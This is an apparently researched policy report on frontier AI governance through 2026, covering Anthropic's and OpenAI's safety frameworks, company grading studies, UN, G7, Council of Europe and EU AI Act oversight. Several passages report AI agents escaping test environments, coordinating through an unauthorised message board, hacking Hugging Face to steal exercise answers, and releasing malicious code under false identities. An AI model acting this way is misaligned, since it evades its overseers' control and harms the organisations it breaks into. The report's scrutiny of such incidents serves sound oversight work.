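One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated the remark.

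Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, at first viewed the change negatively but became more favourable. They point out that the old promise was already conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund would rather a company were honest about its limits than maintain a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

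Their worries are serious too. Without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and other companies may drop similar pledges without adopting the extra reporting. Anthropic also still assesses most of its own work. Its rules require an outside review of a risk report only when a model is extremely capable and the company has removed significant parts of the published version. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had simply broken its commitments.

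Anthropic explained its policy changes publicly and at length, as the Seoul signatories had agreed to do. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with undertaking IV, the promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. Under the policy, the company could publish a report concluding that a model's risk was unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Undertaking IV contains no exception for what competitors do, and Anthropic signed it when the race between companies was already well under way.

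Anthropic has kept revising the policy since. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026.

The retreat has not been complete. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its development over safety for the first time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had determined that Astra, an unreleased model, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that its framework committed it to pausing development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports more cautiously that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. If Axios' account is right, OpenAI deserves credit for pausing before it had confirmed the risk level.

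This is the best evidence so far that a written threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI had set the rule in advance, and when it applied at an inconvenient moment, the company gave up two weeks of work despite competition in which weeks matter. But OpenAI may have had other reasons. Another of its unreleased models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny. It said that the breach had underlined the urgency of its new safeguards but that they were not a direct reaction to it.

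OpenAI also decided for itself when the model had reached the limit and when work could resume. On the day it disclosed the pause, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

Both companies, along with the head of Google DeepMind, had by then said they would support a wider slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these offers require several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that each can verify. None defined what would trigger or end a pause, and none offered to go first, though each company had made its Seoul promise without waiting for the others.

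### Grading the companies

Two larger studies examined what companies do beyond their frameworks. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first, meeting 25 of the 30 criteria (83%), and Apple came last with 13%. Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul commitments. Their published scores average 63%, against 53% for the whole group, but these ten include most of the largest developers.

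The weakest item was the security of model weights. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. The second-weakest item was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which averaged 34%, with eight companies scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by agreeing to give the American institute access to their models. They were also the only two to show red-teaming across every risk area named in the commitments.

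A company may say nothing about weight security only out of caution. But a reward scheme for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that has one will normally advertise it. The eight companies that scored zero on that item therefore probably have no such scheme.

The AI Safety Index covers more recent conduct. For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. It used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

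| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Each of the nine companies got its lowest or joint-lowest score on plans for controlling AI that might match or exceed human abilities, where none got above a D+. The order of the companies is more informative than their exact scores, because the experts applied their own standards and two of the indicators give credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an open letter against building superintelligence. A reader who disagreed with the letter would not count a missing endorsement as evidence of unsafe conduct. Still, Wang and colleagues, using a different method and list of promises,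 also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three.

Both studies depend on what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their reports and has to assume they are truthful. When it records that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework, it is relying on Anthropic's answer to the survey. A score based on documents can therefore be too high as well as too low. On whistleblowing, for example, the institute's reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had track records inconsistent with their policies, but they could do so only because former staff and journalists had made particular cases public. Nobody outside a company would normally learn that it had skipped a test its framework required, or had stopped a test early because the launch date was close.

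### Do the Chinese commitments mirror Seoul?

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the commitments in Seoul. In December 2024 they and other Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments in China. METR's March 2025 index refers to a Carnegie article that, by METR's description, shows how the Chinese commitments "mirror" the Seoul ones.

The two sets of commitments partly overlap. Under Commitment I of the Chinese text, as updated in July 2025 and quoted in the AI Safety Index, companies should "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which resembles the Seoul promise to set thresholds. Under Commitment IV, they should run regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) to find weaknesses in their infrastructure. The closest match at Seoul is the promise to invest in cybersecurity. Such tests show whether a thief could steal a model, but not whether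 the model could help someone build a weapon.

The likeness is much weaker in what a company must do next. At Seoul, companies promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable risks and hold back any model that stayed above the thresholds. A company could define a "realistic" baseline, find that its model fell short and release it anyway without contradicting the wording of Commitment I. "Mirror" fairly describes some of the topics but overstates how similar the duties are.

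The difference has mattered less in practice than one might expect. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had not published frameworks of their own, and one of its reviewers dismissed such signatures as "generic". But Mistral, which signed at Seoul, had not published one either, and Zhipu had signed both sets of commitments.

The lack of a public document may also reveal less about a Chinese company than about a Western one. Chinese developers answer to regulators under binding rules and have less of a tradition of publishing their own safety policies, so the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation before they graded. The reviewers still considered it "complete passivity" for a company to leave its strategy for highly advanced AI entirely to the government.

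## The United Nations, the G7 and the Council of Europe

The Seoul summit left no organisation in charge of checking on the companies afterwards. The United Nations, the G7 and the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU) all work on AI from year to year, so in principle they could do this, though their powers differ greatly.

| Body or process | What it can require, and of whom | What it has produced |
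|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Nothing | A first report and a study of AI agents, 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Nothing | One session, July 2026 |
| UN Security Council | Action by every UN member state, unless a permanent member vetoes it | One meeting on the safety of frontier AI, September 2026 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Nothing | A code of conduct and companies' answers to a questionnaire |
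| Council of Europe convention | Laws or other measures by states that ratify it, once it is in force | 21 signatures, one ratification |

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding agreement on digital technology. Much of its section on AI consists of general aims, such as compatible standards and help for poorer countries. It also makes two verifiable promises, to set up an international scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The governments at the Paris summit in February 2025 had only repeated the Compact's two promises, so the summit deserves little of the credit.

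The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, which it presented in Geneva in July. The report covers seven fields, from the economy to child safety, so frontier AI takes up only part of it. According to the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. If so, the two governments could together regulate most of the hardware that frontier developers need, and an international agreement would have to include both to cover all of it.

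The panel also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. Because capacity at that rate grows three- to eightfold in a year, the panel planned shorter briefs between its annual reports, on the environment, child safety and how well different policy instruments work. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September the panel also published an account of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face.

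This is the closest the UN has come to investigating an AI accident, and the panel did it within about ten weeks. But the panel has no power to demand a company's logs or question its staff, so it depends on what those involved choose to disclose. Its co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This probably helps the panel keep the cooperation of governments that disagree about regulation, but it leaves others to decide what to do about the findings.

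The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to be where governments discuss this. Its first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and campaigners. The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. The EU's representative argued for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

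The more than 1,500 written submissions sent in before the dialogue show disagreement about its purpose. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Since governments control the agenda, capacity-building is likely to get more time.

Two weeks after the session, Tanner and colleagues' forum of officials and experts discussed how it had gone. Several participants were fairly positive, because the panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and because poorer countries had a real chance to influence the debate. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless it renews the mandate, the dialogue will end before the panel set up to inform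 it does.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The UN Security Council can also make decisions that member states must carry out under the UN Charter. These decisions need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In 2004 the Council used this power on dangerous technology, requiring every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could, in theory, similarly require every state to make AI developers report serious incidents.

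The Security Council had discussed AI before, but mostly in relation to war. Pytlak notes in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* that four Council members issued a joint statement on AI and international security at the end of 2025. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the September 2026 meeting was the first to deal specifically with the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

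France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited the break-in at Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, when OpenAI's models tried to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude had also broken into another company's systems and tried to release malicious code under false identities, although they were supposed to have no internet access. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew of every such incident. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

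The Council heard from Bengio and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) recorded their specific requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments about new vulnerabilities. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested building systems that let states evaluate frontier models and verify each other's conduct. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according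 to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Together, these requests cover outside evaluation and incident reporting, two of the five oversight duties. The executives did not need the Council's permission to start on either. A company can already send its incident reports to any government it likes, and the companies themselves wrote most of the weak clauses on outside testing in the safety frameworks. The executives can reasonably reply that one company's report is of limited use if its competitors define an incident differently or keep their reports secret.

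All five permanent members spoke. The fullest comparison of their positions is in Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a report in Chinese for the state news agency Xinhua.

| Country | Speaker | Position on international oversight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Rapid progress is no reason to pause AI or to govern it globally |
| China | Fu Cong, ambassador to the UN | The UN should be the main channel for governing AI, under a framework with broad consensus |
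| Russia | Deputy ambassador to the UN | Humans must keep control of AI, but each state should decide how; talks must be between governments and rest on consensus |
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | States should write common rules within the UN, strengthen supervision and create a global mechanism |
| United Kingdom | Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and must prepare for accidents |

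The American refusal was the bluntest. Kratsios told the Council that worries about control of AI were no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to Borenstein and Peltz's (2026) Associated Press report, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*. The Center on International Cooperation quotes a further warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Although the United States objects to global institutions, it still accepts some agreements. The Center reports that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in the same week as the meeting.

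China's position sounds like the opposite, and the Center describes it that way, but it would place few demands on Chinese developers. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on risks that arise from AI itself as well as from its misuse, which is compatible with incident reporting. Much of the speech, though, was about access. Fu defended each country's right to choose its own AI products, praised open-source models and attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, presumably with American export controls in mind. In Xinhua's account, Fu did not propose that outsiders test anyone's models. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported that when the Council debated new technology again on 24 November, Fu repeated that the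 UN should be the main channel and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security".

Russia calls for human control, but would let each state decide what control means, which leaves no common standard to check. It also wants talks to proceed by consensus, which would let any participant block such a standard.

France and the United Kingdom were therefore the only permanent members to argue for common international rules that would clearly apply to companies. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Miliband said the executives had told governments "in stark terms" that they couldn't be left to prevent disaster alone, and that Britain would pursue a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

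The meeting was a briefing, and neither the Associated Press nor Xinhua reported that the Council adopted a resolution or agreed a statement. A month later, Barrot said it marked the first stage of a slow but irreversible effort at regulation. "Irreversible" is hard to justify while the United States can veto any decision and has twice said it opposes the whole idea. Interest in AI at the UN has grown, however. In the month of the meeting, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the UN was not leading but had not yet been shut out.

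### The G7's code of conduct and questionnaire

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Agreement should be easier than at the UN because most large Western frontier developers are based in G7 countries and China is not a member. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the group started the Hiroshima AI Process, which led that October to a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

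The code lists eleven actions. Developers should test models before and after release, with help from independent outsiders, and fix the risks they find. They should publish their policies for managing risk, share information about incidents and protect their model weights. The code therefore touches on four of the five oversight duties. It is vague about when to stop. Developers should not build or release systems that pose substantial risks to safety or human rights, but the code sets no threshold for "substantial" and, unlike the Seoul commitments, doesn't call for developers to set one.

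In February 2025 the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework through which developers can explain how they apply the code. It is a long questionnaire in seven parts:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
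- how it marks AI-made content
- what safety research it supports
- how its work serves wider human interests

The OECD published the first twenty sets of answers that April. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did several Japanese firms, including Fujitsu and NTT.

The questionnaire makes developers easier to compare than the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, because every participant gets the same questions and readers can see which ones it left blank. But developers answer with descriptions, which the OECD publishes without auditing. A developer can answer the question on outside testing with "we use outside testers where appropriate", whether it used them for every model last year or for none. Developers cannot fail the questionnaire, and participation is voluntary.

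Officials are still working on the Hiroshima Process and updated its reporting framework in May 2026, around a meeting of the G7's digital and technology ministers. A month later the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, where they had lunch with AI executives, including people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. The leaders adopted nine declarations. None mentions the Hiroshima Process, according to Tanner and colleagues, although the leaders did discuss sharing information about incidents. Their most concrete commitments on AI concerned children and included chatbots that adapt their language to a user's age and joint action against AI-generated abuse material.

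The OECD can go on collecting answers even if the leaders' texts omit the process. But the omission weakens the only penalty a voluntary scheme has, embarrassment, because heads of government who no longer mention the questionnaire are unlikely to raise the matter with a company that skips it.

The G7 Research Group, an outside group at the University of Toronto, regularly grades members on whether they keep their summit promises. It selects some commitments from each summit and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act. It then converts the average score *s* to a percentage with the formula 50 × (*s* + 1). For example, if four of the eight members earn +1 on a pledge to promote the code of conduct, three earn 0 and one earns −1, the average is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375, and the compliance rate is about 69%.

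Only half of the members fully kept their promise, though the 69% figure can easily be misread as the share of members that kept it or the share of the promise they kept. If all eight had done only a little, the rate would still be 50%. The scores also measure what governments do, whereas the duties in the code fall on companies. For a pledge to promote the code, the scorers look for conferences, funding and official guidance, so a government could get full marks even if every developer on its territory ignored the code. The method suits promises about a government's own actions but is a poor guide to whether anybody tested a model.

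### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only one of these texts written as law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

States that join must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties are general, as is usual in a framework convention, and each state chooses how to meet them. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* sets out the main chapters. The chapter on remedies requires that people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected can get information about the system and complain to an authority. Another requires states to have a process for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium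 or a ban. States must also report periodically to a conference of the treaty's members and appoint an independent body to oversee compliance at home.

The treaty's rules are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. States must also address risks from other private companies, but they can either apply the treaty's obligations to those companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The declarations listed under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database differ on this choice. Norway will apply the obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying them. The EU will meet its obligation through its existing AI Act.

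The treaty's exceptions matter more for frontier AI. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

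Suppose a company trains a model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent, and keeps it in the laboratory while staff study it. The treaty's research exception probably applies, although the danger may already be serious if the model's weights are easy to steal. If the company then adapts the model for an army, the defence exception applies. If it sells the model to the public, the treaty covers it, but national law determines what the company must do. The treaty has no category for the most capable models, sets no threshold of computing power or capability, and does not require developers to let outsiders test a model before release. It applies to frontier developers only when a government decides that protecting human rights requires rules for them.

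Any such effect is still distant because the treaty is not in force. It has 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026, and the database lists a single ratification, by the EU. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

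Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the other signatories are member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Together with the EU, any three of these plus one more signatory would be enough. If all four ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would enter into force by 1 April 2027.

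It could therefore become law without the countries where most frontier developers are based. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, and given what Kratsios told the Security Council, it is unlikely to do so under President Trump. China has not signed. In the EU, developers of the largest models already have duties under the AI Act, and ratification adds no new ones. It might make those duties somewhat harder to repeal, since the treaty would still require the EU to control the risks from private companies in some way. But the treaty's wording is so general that a much weaker law than the AI Act could probably satisfy it.

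## The European Union: binding duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act binds every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including those that have no office there or have signed no voluntary commitments. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. Its AI Office has used the mildest of its powers, sending developers formal questions, but by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a model evaluation, a formal proceeding or a fine.

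### From training run to fine

Article 53 sets basic duties for all developers of general-purpose models. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep technical documentation and share it with authorities and with companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes.

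These duties mainly help copyright owners and other businesses. The rules that matter for frontier AI apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to models with "high-impact capabilities". The definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, covers harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through products built on a model.

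Suppose a Californian developer plans to sell a model in Europe after training it with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

1. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It may therefore have to do so before training ends.
2. The developer can argue that this particular model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the model goes on a public list, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.
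3. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use", in the wording that activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces.
4. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it to the AI Office "without undue delay".
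5. Throughout, the developer must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

When deciding whether to add a model below the threshold to the category, the Commission weighs criteria such as the model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The percentage determines the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of roughly $20,000 in South Korea. The same ceiling applies to a developer that gives the Commission false information or refuses it access to a model.

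Article 55 names no specific dangerous capability and doesn't specify how low a risk must be before a developer may release a model.

### The code of practice

Independent experts wrote the code of practice to fill these gaps. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after three drafts and a missed deadline in May. The code is meant to help developers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones", a phrase quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

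The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Under it, they write a safety framework that covers at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers decide how much risk is acceptable and define their limits in terms of what a model can do. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks fall within those limits.

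The Act and the code cover the five oversight duties unevenly:

| Duty | AI Act | Safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Not required | Full framework goes to the AI Office; a public summary only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Testing before release | Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing | Results go into the report on each model |
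| Outside evaluation | Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model | Developers use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator |
| Reporting serious incidents | Article 55, "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Stopping at agreed risk limits | No fixed limit; Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Developers go ahead only if the risks meet their own criteria |

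The incident-reporting deadlines are the most precise part of the rules. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The code requires less publication than the Seoul commitments, because a developer may satisfy it without showing the public its whole framework. But the AI Office receives a document that a company might have cut heavily before putting it online, and it can ask questions about it. This is probably better for judging whether a model is safe, though outsiders have to trust the AI Office's assessment.

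The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The first list had about 26 names (Kroet, 2025), so the total has fallen, although the large developers have stayed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign the code, and the list contains no Chinese developer.

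Meta said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act in its details, since Article 55 does not mention independent evaluators or a five-day deadline. But a company that doesn't sign the code has no duty to follow those details. It can show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act, though it gives up the ready-made method that the code provides.

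Signing the code doesn't prove compliance. Under Article 55(2), in the text that Eduverse reproduces, developers can rely on the code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification written by European standards bodies. Only the standard will give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

### A year of duties without enforcement

| Date | What begins to apply |
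|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems, postponed from August 2026 |
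| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

For the first year, developers had legal duties that the Commission couldn't enforce. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office held what it called technical compliance dialogues with them and expected to continue these after August 2026, using formal powers if cooperation failed. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the approach in that period as "very cooperative".

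The extra two years for older models probably matter little for frontier AI. Developers replace their best models every few months, and few people will still be using a model from July 2025 in August 2027.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The enforcement powers come in four steps, which Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in Chinese, sets out by article of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Announced use by early December 2026 |
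|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | At least two rounds of requests |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | None |
| 93 | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Impose fines | None |

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received them but wouldn't say which, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

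Virkkunen said the security requests had not gone to every developer because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the two companies had been in talks with the Commission since at least July, after their agents hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

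The Commission confirmed those requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It said it had asked the two companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and had asked whether the EU had been affected and what they had changed as a result.

It is unclear how well incident reporting worked in the OpenAI case. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. But according to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post. In that case, the notification came too late to give the AI Office the early warning that such reports are supposed to provide.

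The Commission may legally ask questions, evaluate models and demand changes before it opens a proceeding that could end in a fine. Some news reports call the questioning an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't mean that a proceeding has opened. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how both stages work. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces its text.

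The EU's rules on access go well beyond what companies promised in Seoul. The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own staff have, or more. It can also tell the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so the company can't see which weaknesses they are probing. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they had contracts with developers during at least the previous twelve months. Developers can object to an expert but have no veto.

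In an emergency, the Commission can provisionally keep a model off the market before opening a proceeding. But before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The lack of fines after four months is therefore weak evidence that the Commission lacks resolve. The lack of any announced evaluation is stronger evidence, given two serious incidents and documents that the AI Office itself found inadequate. However, Article 92 treats evaluation as a step to take when information requests have not been enough.

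The Commission has talked about stronger measures. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

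That detail could decide the case because the Act covers only models on the EU market and excludes research, development and prototyping before release (Articles 2(8) and 3(63)), as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act reaches a model that escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two cases as the first test of that question.

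The exemption is strongest for an experimental model that the developer never sells in Europe, and much weaker for one it later sells there, because Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. The developer could hardly argue that an escape during testing was irrelevant to its assessment of that model's risks. The AI Office can also ask what one model's escape implies about the company's safeguards for the models it already sells. Still, if the exemption protects purely internal models, the Act does not cover the period when a frontier model is new and its developer understands it least, which may be when it is most dangerous.

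The AI Office also has few people for the job. In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

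A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, makes up for some of this. By simple majority, the panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which allows the Commission to use its powers or to place a model in the systemic-risk category, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, and its members contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

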